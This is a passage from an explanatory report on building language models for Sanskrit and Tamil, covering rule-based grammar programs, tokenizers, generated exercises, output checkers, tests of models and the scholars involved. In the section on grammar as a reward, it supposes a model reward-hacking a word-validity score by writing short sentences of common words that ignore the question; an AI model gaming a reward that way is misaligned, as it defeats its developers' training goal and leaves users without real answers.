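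Researchers had been publishing partial simulations of Pāṇini's grammar since at least 2009, so the university undersold earlier work when it also suggested that the grammar could now be taught to computers for the first time. Krishna and Goyal (2015), in *Towards automating the generation of derivative nouns in Sanskrit by simulating Panini*, built rule 1.4.2 into a program that derives nouns from other nouns. And the largest implementation described here doesn't resolve conflicts between rules by any general principle.

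### Programs that already apply the rules

Arun Prasad, a software engineer, wrote the part of Vidyut that derived *bhavati* above. That part implements just over 2,000 of the roughly 4,000 rules, including rules from all the major sections, along with about 500 rules from a supplementary text on irregular suffixes. It handles verbs, nouns and most derived words well, but compounds and accent only partly.

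Prasad ordered the rules by hand, choosing whatever order produced the right words, so he says in *Implementing Pāṇini's grammar* that he is implementing the grammar rather than simulating it. Where one rule should block another, the program tries the blocking rule first. It runs one rule, 6.1.66, at two different points because some words need it early and others need it late. The program handles optional rules more systematically. It first accepts every option, then reruns the derivation with different options rejected to find all the permitted forms.

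Ordering the rules by hand makes the program very fast, but the program can't show why one rule beat another. Its tests, which generate about 1.7 million words, run in under a minute on a 2019 laptop. Prasad can therefore retest everything after each change, which matters because changing one rule can break seemingly unrelated words. Most of the expected answers come from two traditional commentaries. Passing these tests is good evidence that the program gives the answers grammarians give, but it doesn't measure how much of a real Sanskrit text the program covers.

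Some rules depend on meaning, and these are harder to program. *Computational Modelling of the Apatyādhikāra in the Aṣṭādhyāyī* (Ayachit and Satuluri, 2026) covers the rules for forming words for descendants. They belong to a larger group, on nouns formed from other nouns, that makes up about a quarter of the Aṣṭādhyāyī. A descendant of Śiva, for example, is a *śaiva*. The usual suffix for a noun in *-a* would give *śaivi*, but *śiva* is on a list of exceptions in rule 4.1.112, which prescribes another suffix. The program stores each rule with its suffix, meaning and conditions, and the user has to state the intended meaning before the program can choose a suffix. Ayachit and Satuluri programmed about 60 of the section's nearly 90 rules. They left out the rest partly because some need complex information about meaning or the world. Experts judged the results on 175 textbook examples highly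 accurate.

Gérard Huet and Pawan Goyal's Sanskrit Heritage reader (unrelated to Articul8's "Sanskrit Heritage Model and Platform") works in the opposite direction, from a written line back to its words. A language model both reads questions and writes answers, so a developer who wanted rules for both would need both kinds of software.

### A tokenizer that follows the grammar

Ordinary tokenizers cut Sanskrit words without regard to grammar. An obvious remedy is to undo the sandhi first and then cut between roots, stems and affixes. ArthaLabs' *Panini Tokenizer* (2025) does this with a splitting program and a dictionary, and falls back on single characters when the grammar fails. It split four long philosophical compounds into 27 tokens in total, compared with 65 for the tokenizer of Google's MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 90 for Alibaba's Qwen2.

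Four compounds are a very small test, and the comparison may be unfair. ArthaLabs gives the compounds in SLP1, a spelling system for computers that uses Roman letters in unusual ways (*jñāna*, "knowledge", becomes *jYAna*). If the other two tokenizers were also given SLP1, the text was unlike almost anything they were built for.

One of the splits also looks wrong. The tokenizer divides *sāmarthyam* ("capability") into *sāman*, *arthy* and *am*, but *sāman* means a chant, and *sāmarthyam* comes from *samartha*, "capable". A model that used this tokenizer could probably learn to ignore the unrelated meaning, but then the split wouldn't provide the supposed advantage of meaningful tokens.

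ArthaLabs reports no test of a language model trained with its tokenizer, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. A tokenizer also runs before the model processes the sentence, so when a line has two possible splits, it has to pick one without using the context. ByT5-Sanskrit processes single bytes instead, which leaves that decision to the model. Adding new tokens to an existing model also requires further training, because the model has to learn a set of numbers for each one before it can use them well. For a company that starts with an open-weight model, as Articul8 did for its energy model, the tokenizer is probably the least attractive place to put the grammar.

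### Training examples made by rule

A program like Prasad's can also write exercises. For each verb root it goes through every combination of tense or mood, person and number, derives the form, and stores it with its description. One exercise might ask for the present active third person singular of *bhū*, with *bhavati* as the answer. With ten tenses and moods, three persons and three numbers, each root has up to

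10 × 3 × 3 = 90

active forms, which makes about 177,000 for the 1,967 roots that Bhavana counts. Generating them takes seconds or minutes. A developer can then fine-tune a model on these pairs, or on the whole derivation with its rule numbers. The second option would also address the complaint that chatbots answer questions about Pāṇini with the wrong rules, because the model would see each number next to what the rule does thousands of times.

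In *A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing*, Banerjee and Varshney (2026) similarly recommend that programs generate grammatical analyses in bulk and that people validate them, so that researchers get large collections of reliable examples.

A complete table of verb forms doesn't show how common each form is in real Sanskrit. *Bhavati* is very common in the literature, while many of the 177,000 forms may not occur in any surviving text. A model that saw them all equally often could start to favour obscure forms where a Sanskrit author would have used a plain one. Any mistake in the rule program would also reappear in every word that depends on it. Mixing a modest number of generated forms into ordinary text should limit both problems. A convincing trial would train the same model with and without the generated examples, then test it on roots left out of them, but no published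 result of this kind was found for a large model.

### Checking the output

With a checker, the model writes its answer as usual. A program then splits the text into words and looks each one up in a table of forms the grammar can produce. If a word has no valid analysis, the program has the model try again or warns the user. The digital edition of Śaṅkara's commentaries described earlier runs a related check on its splits.

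Looking up single words catches only some mistakes. In *rāmo vanaṃ gacchanti*, "Rāma go to the forest", every word is correct, but the singular subject has a plural verb. To find this error, a checker has to identify the subject, which is much harder than looking up words. Sandhi also makes word lookup more lenient. A program that may split a line anywhere the rules allow can sometimes divide an invented word into several short real ones and accept it.

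False alarms are the other problem. Suppose the table lacks 2 percent of the valid words in ordinary text. If the gaps fall independently, the chance that a correct 20-word passage contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the checker would reject about a third of perfectly good passages. Names and technical terms would be the likeliest victims. A warning to the user is therefore safer than automatic rejection until the table is very nearly complete.

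### Letting the model consult the grammar

Many current models can call other programs. A Sanskrit model could send a grammar program a root and a description of the form it needs, receive the derived form with the numbers of the rules used, and include both in its answer. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, and a correction to the grammar takes effect at once.

This looks like the best choice for questions about grammar itself. A student who asks how *bhavati* comes from *bhū* would get the derivation in the table above from a program that applies Pāṇini's rules rather than guessing, and could look up each rule. This approach would also suit Articul8, which already sells answers that specialists can trace.

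Such a program helps less with reading a text, because the model must supply a detailed description of a word before it can use the program. To derive *kārayan* ("causing to do"), a user of Prasad's program must specify the root *kṛ*, a causative suffix, a participle suffix, masculine gender, nominative case and singular number. A model that can supply all this has already analysed the word, and the program can only confirm that the analysis leads to the right spelling. If the model supplies the wrong description, the program may still return a valid word that doesn't belong in the sentence.

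Developers can also put grammatical guidance in the prompt instead of using software. Das and colleagues tried this in a comparison of ways to turn verse into prose order. They gave general-purpose models instructions and worked examples based on Pāṇini's grammar and on methods from the commentaries, and they also fine-tuned some of these models. None matched the small specialised model, a fine-tuned ByT5-Sanskrit, and human judges agreed with the automatic scores. Das and colleagues still see prompting as useful where there is no collection of verses to train on. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grammar, because the ByT5-Sanskrit model also differed in size, training and how it reads text. But it suggests that describing the rules to a 2024 or 2025 model was a poor substitute for training on examples of the task.

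### Grammar as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the rule program can score the model's derivations by comparing their results with its own. Exercises with one definite answer suit this well, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Prasad's program would also be fast enough, since it can produce 1.7 million words a minute on an old laptop.

Scoring free composition is riskier. If the reward were simply the share of words in the answer that the grammar can derive, the model could get a perfect score with short sentences of common words, whether or not they answered the question. A sentence can also be grammatical but make no sense, such as *vanaṃ rāmaṃ khādati*, "the forest eats Rāma". A developer would need a second score for meaning, from scholars or another model, but that would bring back the disagreements that the rules were supposed to avoid.

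Articul8 already uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its industrial models, so it could plausibly have trained Laya with generated exercises and grammatical rewards without changing its process much. A program that the model calls would be just as easy to add. A published trial of grammatical rewards in Sanskrit would be more informative than these guesses, but none was found.

### What the rules can't decide

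Banerjee and Varshney, citing earlier work on Pāṇini's formalism, stress that the Aṣṭādhyāyī gives a single derivation for every grammatical sentence. This holds only when the intended meaning is already known. *Śveto dhāvati* has two valid derivations, one for each reading. The rules can exclude an ungrammatical third reading, but they can't determine which of the two valid readings is intended.

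The grammar also describes the language of a particular time. Bhavana places that language between Vedic, the language of the oldest scriptures, and classical Sanskrit. Pāṇini knew the Vedic texts and made allowances for them, often by stating that a rule applies only variably there. *Mantrebhiḥ*, the wrong answer in the conflict above, has an ending that is normal in Vedic. A checker therefore has to take the kind of text into account before marking such a form as a mistake. Where Pāṇini allows variation without specifying it, a program can accept both forms but can't predict which one will appear in a hymn.

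The epics cause a different problem because they contain forms that Pāṇini's rules don't allow. For "having taken", the rules require *gṛhītvā*, and allow the ending *-ya* only when the verb has a prefix, as in *pragṛhya*. The epic poets also wrote plain *gṛhya*. Commentators usually excuse such forms as the privilege of ancient sages. A model trained to reject everything outside the Aṣṭādhyāyī might correct them even when quoting the Mahābhārata, which would make the quotation inaccurate.

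Later authors mostly followed Pāṇini's rules for single words, but used some more often and others less often than before. *Transformer-Enabled Diachronic Analysis of Vedic Sanskrit* (2026) traced grammatical features through a historical collection of 1.47 million words and found a large increase in compounding, while some older verb features declined. The system detected only about half of the features it was meant to find, so the details are uncertain, but the growth of compounds is familiar to readers of both Vedic hymns and later philosophical commentaries. A model can use rules to determine that a long compound is possible, but it has to learn from texts how likely one is in a given century.

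### Rules or more text?

The best argument for rules is that Sanskrit has too little clean text for a model to learn everything by example. Arnab Bhattacharya, a computer scientist at IIT Kanpur, makes a broader case. According to Chanakya University's *CIKS Lecture Series -4*, he contrasted language models, which learn statistically from vast amounts of data, with centuries of Indian work on grammar and meaning, and warned against simply carrying over methods designed for English. His argument is a good reason for AI researchers to work with Sanskritists, but it doesn't show that a model needs explicit rules.

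Banerjee and Varshney base their argument more directly on the scarcity of data. They say that centuries of contact with Sanskrit gave the languages of India a shared structure, which Pāṇini's categories describe. If researchers labelled all these languages in the same way, a model could apply what it learned from one to the others, and many small collections would work like a single large one. They cite an experiment in which pooling data from several Indian languages raised accuracy in grammatical labelling by 7 percent. In another study they cite, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages could help a model of a language with little data about as much as enlarging that language's own collection by up to a third. The benefit depended mainly on how similar the languages' sentence structures were.

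These results support sharing data between related languages. They are weaker evidence for using Pāṇini's grammar, because the 7 percent gain came without any Pāṇinian labels. Banerjee and Varshney expect explicit labels to add more, and they cite some encouraging studies, including one in which labels for Pāṇini's sentence roles improved question answering. But the gain is also consistent with the opposite view, that a model can learn much of the common structure without labels once it has enough related text.

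ByT5-Sanskrit is the best example on that side, because it learned to split lines without programmed sandhi rules. But the scholars who annotated some of its training text had learned grammar from a tradition that goes back to Pāṇini, so his analysis reached the model indirectly. Annotated examples also contain information that the rules lack, such as which of two grammatical splits a careful reader preferred.

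This suggests using rules where examples are scarce. A model's training text will contain *bhavati* many thousands of times, so deriving it once more adds nothing. But the text may never contain a particular past-tense form of a rare root, and a program that applies the rules has a clear advantage there. It has the same advantage with rule numbers, which seldom appear in ordinary prose.

Banerjee and Varshney also ask whether models trained on Indian languages learn to represent Pāṇini's categories without being taught them. Researchers could test this with his sentence roles, the *kārakas*, which describe what each participant does in an action. In *rāmo vanaṃ gacchati*, "Rāma goes to the forest", Rāma is the agent and has the nominative ending. In the passive version, *rāmeṇa vanaṃ gamyate*, Rāma is still the agent but has the instrumental ending. A researcher could record the numbers inside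 a model as it reads many active sentences, train a simple classifier to pick out the agent from those numbers, and then test it on passive sentences. If the classifier still found the agent, the model would have learned something close to Pāṇini's category, and labels for it would probably add little. If the classifier picked the nominative noun instead, the case for teaching the category explicitly would be much stronger.

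## What does a model of Tamil need that a model of Sanskrit does not?

A Tamil model has to handle a living language as well as a classical one. People speak Tamil quite differently from how they write it, and many type it in Roman letters. The model would also have to read poems about two thousand years old without giving their words modern meanings. Tamil has far more digital text than Sanskrit, but very little of it is classical. The oldest Tamil grammar also covers matters that no program can derive step by step, such as which landscape suits which stage of a love affair.

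### What is known about Sol

Very little is public about Sol, which Hindustan Times presents as having the same general purpose as Laya. None of the sources found names the scholars behind it, the texts it was trained on or the grammar it follows. It could be a finished product, a prototype or an early project.

Less is documented about the Tamil model than about the Sanskrit one, which has at least had a public launch and for which there is Arul's description of the platform. The account of the June funding plan doesn't mention Tamil, which is weak evidence that Sol started later or is less advanced.

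Sol's name, Tamil for "word", may be a small clue to what a Tamil model needs. Scholars transliterate the word as *col*, and the second book of the Tolkāppiyam, the oldest surviving Tamil grammar, is the *Collatikāram*, or "book on words". Articul8 may have had that book in mind, or only the everyday word.

### Spoken, written and romanised Tamil

Tamil is a Dravidian language, while Sanskrit is Indo-European. Tamil has borrowed many Sanskrit words, but its grammar is different, so a program that applies Pāṇini's rules is of little use for building Tamil words. Sarveswaran (2024), in *Morphology and Syntax of the Tamil Language*, counts more than 78 million native speakers of Tamil, in countries including India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore.

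Tamil speakers use one form of the language for writing and formal occasions and another for conversation. "From the house" is *vīṭṭiliruntu* in writing but something like *vīṭṭuleruntu* in speech. Sometimes the whole word changes. For "all", *Literary and Colloquial Dialect Identification for Tamil using Acoustic Features* (2024) gives *aṉaittu* as the literary word and *ellā* as the colloquial one. Colloquial Tamil has no official spelling, so even people who pronounce a word alike may write it differently.

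*IruMozhi* (2023) compared literary sentences with two people's spoken versions of them. The spoken versions resembled each other much more than they resembled the originals, which suggests that spoken Tamil is regular enough for a model to learn. *Literary and Colloquial Tamil Dialect Identification* (2024) likewise describes a common colloquial form that speakers of different regional dialects understand. But Sarveswaran notes that some speakers within Sri Lanka can't always understand one another, and that Sri Lanka and Tamil Nadu differ on some technical terms. In Singapore, Tamil Murasu's editorial *சிங்கப்பூர் தமிழ் AI* (2026) called on teachers, journalists and experts to work together to remove AI errors from the country's Tamil.

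Romanised Tamil, often mixed with English and known as Tanglish, adds a third form. The best recent evidence of how people type to a Tamil chatbot comes from *Agaram 2.5B*, by Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026). They trained a small Tamil model from scratch and opened an early version to the public for four days in October 2026. In the first two days, an AI labelled 45 percent of visitors' messages as Tanglish, 37 percent as English and 13 percent as Tamil in its own script. Visitors to a hobbyist project may not be typical, but a model that handled only formal written Tamil would have failed on most of their messages.

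One of their examples is *Kalvi pathi oru Thirukkural sollu*, "tell me a Thirukkural couplet about education". The Tirukkuṟaḷ is a classical collection of 1,330 couplets on ethics, politics and love. Tamil Murasu reports that IIT Madras is building a model around it. To answer this request, a system has to understand colloquial Tamil in Roman letters, find a suitable couplet in old Tamil in Tamil script, quote it exactly, and explain it in language the user knows. A Sanskrit model has less need to connect colloquial and classical forms of the language, because hardly anyone asks for a verse in colloquial Sanskrit.

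Spelling makes the first of these steps harder. According to r12a, a reference site on writing systems, the single Tamil letter க can sound like *k*, *g* or *h*, among other sounds, depending on its position. People who type Tamil in Roman letters may spell a word as it sounds or as it is written in Tamil script. Romanised Tamil written by people is also scarce. Kumaresan and colleagues trained on about 1.35 billion tokens of romanised Tamil, but people had written only about 20 million of them. The rest came from machine translation and conversations generated by another model.

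### Old words and new ones

The Sangam poems are among the earliest Tamil literature. Many are about love or war, and some are guides for travelling performers. CSMC's *Beyond Print* (2025) describes one in which an experienced performer advises another to use the poles of his drum as walking sticks on a slippery mountain path. A modern Tamil speaker needs training to read these poems, partly because the verbs differ. According to Sarveswaran, Old Tamil had two tenses, past and non-past, while modern Tamil has past, present and future.

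Words that have changed their meaning may mislead a language model more than words that have disappeared. *Nāṟṟam* usually means "stench" today, but in classical Tamil it can mean "fragrance". A couplet in the Tirukkuṟaḷ compares the meaning hidden in a girl's smile to the *nāṟṟam* in an unopened bud. A model that had learned the word mostly from modern websites could read it as "stench" and turn the compliment into an insult, even while writing grammatical Tamil.

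A Tamil model would have seen far more modern text than classical. After removing near-duplicates, Kumaresan and colleagues had about 18.6 billion tokens of Tamil that hadn't come from machine translation or romanised sources. Project Madurai, a digital library of older Tamil writing, has about 45 million tokens in total, roughly one four-hundredth as many. De Luca and colleagues' Sanskrit collection has 73.1 million. The tokenizers differ and neither library is complete, so these figures don't show that Sanskrit has more digitised literature. But they suggest that having millions of living speakers has added much less to the supply of classical Tamil text than to that of modern Tamil.

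The imbalance became visible when Kumaresan and colleagues used an automatic filter to find damaged scans. The filter scored texts against a vocabulary from modern web pages, so old words looked like scanning errors. It flagged 29 percent of Project Madurai's classical texts, although they were perfectly readable, and the team stopped using it on classical texts. A developer who didn't read the rejected texts could have thrown away much of the material that a heritage model most needs.

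### Words made of suffixes

Tamil builds words by adding suffixes to a stem, usually with one job for each suffix. *Vīṭṭiliruntu* breaks down like this:

- *vīṭu* means "house". Before most case suffixes it doubles its last consonant and becomes *vīṭṭu*.
- *-il* means "in" or "at", and the final *u* of *vīṭṭu* drops out before it.
- *-iruntu* adds the sense of "from".

Tamil puts the plural suffix *-kaḷ* before the case suffixes, as in *vīṭukaḷiliruntu*, "from the houses", whereas Sanskrit normally combines number and case in a single ending. Tamil verbs do combine person, number and gender in one ending, but they can also be much longer. Sarveswaran cites work that found up to four verb roots in a single form. An example is *vantukoṇṭiruntirukkiṟāṉ*, "he has been coming", which contains the roots for "come" and "hold" and uses the root for "be" twice.

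GPT-2's tokenizer, which cuts Devanagari words at every vowel sign, does the same to Tamil. Under its rule, வீட்டிலிருந்து (*vīṭṭiliruntu*) has at least 14 pieces:

வ / ீ / ட / ் / ட / ி / ல / ி / ர / ு / ந / ் / த / ு

Two of the 13 cuts fall on grammatical boundaries. One comes after the fifth piece, where the noun ends, and the other after the seventh, where the suffix *-il* ends. A tokenizer that kept each written letter whole couldn't make either cut, because the letter டி (*ṭi*) contains the last consonant of the noun and the first vowel of the suffix. Developers often treat cuts inside a letter as a fault. In the Agaram tokenizer, 14.3 percent of the cuts in Tamil fall inside a letter, compared with 65.8 percent for Qwen2.5's. Kumaresan and colleagues didn't measure whether these cuts harm the model, and this example suggests some of them could help it.

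Tamil also has sandhi. *Poṉ* ("gold") and *kuṭam* ("pot") join as *poṟkuṭam*, "gold pot". GPT-2's rule cuts பொற்குடம் into at least eight pieces:

ப / ொ / ற / ் / க / ு / டம / ்

Here the boundary between the words survives, after the fourth piece, whereas the Sanskrit vowels in *śveto dhāvati* had merged into a single sign. But the first word no longer looks like *poṉ*. A tokenizer may have one token for பொன் and different ones for பொற், and the model then has to learn that both mean "gold". A reader working back to the original word also has to decide whether *ṟ* was *ṉ* or *l*, because *l* can become *ṟ* too. In Sarveswaran's example, *pul* ("grass") plus *-kaḷ* gives *puṟkaḷ*.

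### How many tokens a Tamil word takes

The rule about vowel signs greatly affects how many tokens a Tamil word needs. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* trained pairs of tokenizers with the same text and vocabulary size, changing only whether vowel signs counted as part of a word. The version that cut words at vowel signs needed 6.85 tokens per Tamil word and the other needed 1.77, the largest ratio among the five languages tested. More training text would hardly help the first version. When the researchers raised the share of Nepali in a similar tokenizer's training text from 5 to 95 percent, the number of tokens per Nepali word changed by only 1.7 percent.

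Recent figures for individual tokenizers vary almost as widely. Kumaresan and colleagues compared their own tokenizer with that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) measured Llama 4's while studying grammar correction, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the results of extending an existing tokenizer for Indian languages. *BHARATI* tested the tokenizer designed around word structure. These studies used different texts, so small differences in the table mean little.

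| Tokenizer | Tokens per Tamil word | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 9.44 in prose, 9.19 in verse | Kumaresan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 5.88 | *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* |
| BHARATI | 2.62 | *BHARATI* |
| Extended tokenizer for Indian languages | 2.29, down from 3.77 before the extension | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
| Agaram 2.5B | 1.55 in prose, 2.29 in verse | Kumaresan and colleagues |

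Qwen2.5 used only 1.35 tokens per English word, though the single Tamil word *vīṭṭiliruntu* expresses what takes three words in English. Agaram's higher figure for verse is more relevant to a heritage model. Kumaresan and colleagues added up to 80 million characters of classical text to the tokenizer's training sample, which reduced the number of tokens needed for verse by at most 3.8 percent.

*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) gives ratios instead. On the same Tamil sentences, its four tokenizers needed 61 to 73 percent as many tokens as GPT-4o's, and 82 to 98 percent as many as those of the Indian models Sarvam-30B and 105B. These ratios imply that Sarvam's tokenizer needs about three quarters as many tokens as GPT-4o's. No Tamil figures were found for the newest models from the leading American companies.

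These numbers would matter if Articul8 built Sol from Llama 4, as it did its energy model. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* reports that Llama 4 needs about 2.3 times as many tokens for a Tamil sentence as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Sharma's tests, Llama 4's tokenizer used fewer than four tokens per Sanskrit word. In that case, Articul8 would have a much better reason to extend or replace the tokenizer for Sol than for Laya.

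As with Sanskrit, fewer tokens don't guarantee a better model. The model card for *Tamil-800M (base)*, a small model trained only on Tamil, reports a score of 0.279 bits per byte for predicting unseen text, where lower is better. Sarvam-1, with nearly four times as many parameters, scored 0.335. Tamil-800M scored better even though it used about twice as many tokens, since its tokenizer covers 5.27 bytes of text per token and Sarvam-1's covers 10.84. The card partly credits Tamil-800M's dedicated tokenizer for the result, but training only on Tamil seems a more likely explanation.

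### The Tolkāppiyam and the Naṉṉūl

The Tolkāppiyam has roughly 1,600 short rules in verse. Sarveswaran reports that it is believed to be more than 2,500 years old, but many historians date it several centuries later. Its three books cover sounds, words and *poruḷ*, the subject matter of poetry. The Naṉṉūl, from the 13th century, covers only sounds and words. It is closer to the modern language, and Sri Lankan school textbooks still follow it.

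Both grammars deal with sandhi at length. The Tolkāppiyam's term for two items that meet is *puṇar-nilai*, "state of combination" (Ciotti 2017, *On the Sandhi between the Tamil and Sanskrit*). It recognises three kinds of change. A sound can turn into another, as in *poṟkuṭam*. A sound can appear, as when *pū* ("flower") and *-kaḷ* make *pūkkaḷ*. A sound can also disappear, as when *maram* ("tree") and *vēr* ("root") make *maravēr*.

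A program can apply rules like these, but it may need to understand the phrase first. In the notation used earlier for Pāṇini, the change in "gold pot" is

po[ṉ → ṟ]kuṭam

The rule applies because *poṉ* describes the pot. In *poṉ kaṭitu*, "the gold is hard", *poṉ* is the subject and keeps its *ṉ*, although a *k* follows it there too. A program that joins words therefore has to account for how they relate. This helps a reader, because the *ṟ* is evidence that the first word describes the second.

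The Tolkāppiyam as a whole is much harder to turn into software than the Aṣṭādhyāyī. Pāṇini derives words, while the Tolkāppiyam mostly starts with existing words, classifies them, and describes how they join and how people use them. Many of its rules appeal to what learned people say. A programmer can code many individual rules, especially from the book on sounds, but would have to supply much of the procedure that connects them.

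The book on poetry doesn't describe a way of producing sentences at all. It divides poems into *akam*, about love, and *puṟam*, about war and public life, and links the landscapes of love poetry to situations:

| Landscape | Setting | Usual situation |
|---|---|---|
| *Kuṟiñci* | Mountains | The lovers meet in secret |
| *Mullai* | Forest and pasture | A woman waits patiently for her husband |
| *Marutam* | Farmland | A couple quarrels over his infidelity |
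| *Neytal* | Seashore | A woman longs anxiously for her lover |
| *Pālai* | Dry wasteland | The lovers part, or elope |

A model that hadn't learned these conventions could translate every word of a poem about a mountain flower and still fail to identify its subject, a secret meeting. Adding the table to the model's input would help, but some poems would remain ambiguous because the Tolkāppiyam allows poets to mix elements from different landscapes.

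Another convention is that love poems don't name the lovers. The Sangam poem *Neṭunalvāṭai* describes a lonely queen and a king away at war but names neither. However, a spear in the poem has a wreath of neem leaves, the emblem of the Pāṇṭiya kings. The medieval commentator Naccinārkkiṉiyar thought the wreath identified the king, so he classed the poem as *puṟam*. Many readers still consider it a love poem. A program can easily check whether a poem contains a name, but not whether a wreath counts as naming someone.

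Metre is the part of Tamil poetics best suited to a program, since the classical metre *veṇpā* strictly limits which kinds of metrical feet can follow one another. Software for Sanskrit verse wouldn't help with this. Muthirulandi (2026) stresses in the Tamil daily Dinamani that *veṇpā* and the common Sanskrit metre *anuṣṭubh* follow the rules of two unrelated language families.

### Programs that analyse Tamil words

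Tamil already has software for analysing words, which takes a form such as *vīṭṭiliruntu* and returns the noun *vīṭu* with its number and case. Sarveswaran reports that researchers have used the description of Tamil in his paper to build a rule-based analyser, which can also generate forms, and a computational grammar. That description sorts nouns into 26 classes by how they change before suffixes, and gives each noun 36 forms. It focuses on contemporary Tamil and draws on modern linguists as well as traditional grammarians. So if Sol uses grammatical rules, they needn't come from the Tolkāppiyam.

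An analyser for modern Tamil will miss many Sangam forms. Some rules of modern Tamil also depend on meaning. Nouns are either rational or irrational, and the verb has to agree with the noun's class. Gods and adult humans are rational, while animals, furniture and infants are irrational. Speakers can use irrational forms for an adult who behaves insanely, so a checker that accepted only rational forms for adults would mark a deliberate insult as a grammatical mistake.

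### Tests of models on Tamil

*Contextual Tamil Spelling and Grammar Correction Using Progressively Fine-Tuned Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the clearest recent test of grammar, gave models 1,000 modern Tamil sentences, 800 with an error and 200 already correct. One model was a 7-billion-parameter version of *Tamil-Llama* (2023), which adapts Meta's Llama 2 to Tamil, partly by adding 16,000 Tamil tokens to its vocabulary. It got 19.0 percent right, slightly less than the 20.0 percent it would have scored by returning every sentence unchanged. Three worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 24.7 percent. An older translation model, mBART-50, scored 69.3 percent after fine-tuning on the task.

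The worked examples mainly led Tamil-Llama to change less text. It spoiled 115 of the 200 correct sentences, down from 144, but left 258 errors untouched, up from 134. As with Sanskrit prose order, training on the task worked much better than prompting. The researchers ran Tamil-Llama in a compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy. It is also a small model from 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what the largest models can do now.

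A small model made for Tamil can translate well. Kumaresan and colleagues tested Agaram 2.5B with chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's characters match those of a human translation. The model scored 56.9 from English into Tamil, compared with 49.2 for Sarvam-1, and it also beat a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The project spent only about $13,900 on computing and paid services for this model and an earlier one. But the test sentences were modern prose, and the developers say the model's factual knowledge is still weak, so it could translate a question about a Sangam poem well and still answer it wrongly.

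The most direct work on classical Tamil is much smaller. Gopinath and Sivanesan (2026), in *Vectorizing Classical Tamil*, matched 1,262 verses with their commentaries, 769 from the three books of the Tolkāppiyam and the rest from two collections of moral verse. They then trained several tiny models from scratch on this material. One model preferred the original word order to an altered one in 107 of 112 comparisons, but 99 of the comparisons only shuffled a line at random, which is a poor test of grammar.

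The same model wrote commentary very poorly. On verses it hadn't seen, its word overlap with the real commentary was 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. A list of the 25 most common commentary words, used for every verse, scored 0.108. Given couplets from the Tirukkuṟaḷ, the model produced text that resembled commentary but shared no words with the couplets. These results show that 1,262 examples are far too few to train a commentary model from scratch, but not how well a large model would do after fine-tuning on the same examples.

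Gopinath and Sivanesan's simplest method may be the most useful to a company that sells traceable answers. It searched for each verse's commentary by matching words, without any training, and ranked the right one first 35.3 percent of the time. The figure was 92 percent for a work whose commentary repeats the words of the verse, but only 28 percent for the Tolkāppiyam's book on sounds. The search compared whole words, so it would treat *vīṭu* and *vīṭṭiliruntu* as unrelated. Reducing words to their stems first would probably help, and a rule-based analyser would be useful for this even if the language model itself needs no rules.

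Large general-purpose models have had even less testing on classical Tamil. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini to work with several Indian traditions, including Sangam poetry, and found their output less faithful in regional languages than in English. But it collected only 54 outputs across all the traditions, and comparing them with English translations probably made the regional-language results look worse. A search found no published test of a leading 2026 model on Sangam poems in the original Tamil. A useful test would include words such as *nāṟṟam*, because a model fluent only in modern Tamil would confidently misinterpret them.

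## What do the scholars contribute, and who decides that a reading is wrong?

Scholars can choose the texts a model learns from, correct them, mark their grammar and judge the model's answers. Public accounts of Laya and Sol mention scholarly expertise only in general terms. The clearest description of scholars' work comes from Articul8's partner in Chennai, which prepares Sanskrit texts for computers. Any competent Sanskritist can correct a model's wrong verb ending, but nobody can decide for everyone how to read a line that great commentators read in opposite ways. When a model explains such a line, it should name the school whose reading it gives.

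### Madras Sanskrit College and Acharya-AI

Madras Sanskrit College, in Chennai's Mylapore district, was founded around 1906, based on the age of 111 given in DT Next's *Ancient Sanskrit College embraces digital tech* (2017). According to Dinamalar, the college and its sister body, the Kuppuswami Sastri Research Institute, cover subjects from Vedānta philosophy and logic to traditional medicine and astrology. That range is useful because one Sanskrit word can be a technical term in several subjects. *Liṅga* means "gender" to a grammarian, but to a logician it means a sign from which we infer something else, as we infer fire from smoke. An expert in only one of these fields could easily approve a mistranslation in the other.

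The college was interested in technology well before the current AI boom. Sitharaman, who launched the Sanskrit platform in 2026, had opened the college's online campus in 2017, when she was commerce minister. The college was then planning to digitise 50,000 palm-leaf manuscripts. The number digitised so far is unknown.

Madras Sanskrit College began its AI project on 2 October 2025 with a lamp-lighting ceremony and a discussion led by two invited experts, according to its *Inauguration of Our AI-Driven Sanskrit Innovation Initiative*. The project was later named Acharya-AI (*ācārya* means "teacher"). The activities the college lists include studying existing language models, documenting what teachers and researchers need, and turning books and manuscripts into machine-readable text. On its *Academics* page, the college offers scholars training in AI tools and a chance to join discussions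 about development. These are sensible first steps, but they don't include training a model. The project's undated home page, *A New Era of Sanskrit Learning Begins Here*, still describes it as "in its ideation and planning phase".

In November 2025 the college was also preparing to work with National Sanskrit University in Tirupati on text processing, teaching tools and large-scale digitisation. The two had not yet signed an agreement, according to Madras Sanskrit College's *MSC now shake hands with NSU* (2025), and no later report of a signing turned up.

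Thanjavur Parampara's blog post *Sanskrit LLM* describes a more ambitious project, in which a 118-year-old Sanskrit institution in Chennai has joined IIT Madras, a leading engineering university, to build a Sanskrit model with access to more than 110,000 texts and manuscripts. It doesn't name the institution, but a second post, *Unlocking India's Ancient Wisdom* (February 2026), identifies it as Madras Sanskrit College. Neither post gives a source, and the stated age is slightly wrong. No original announcement turned up, so the figure of 110,000 is unconfirmed.

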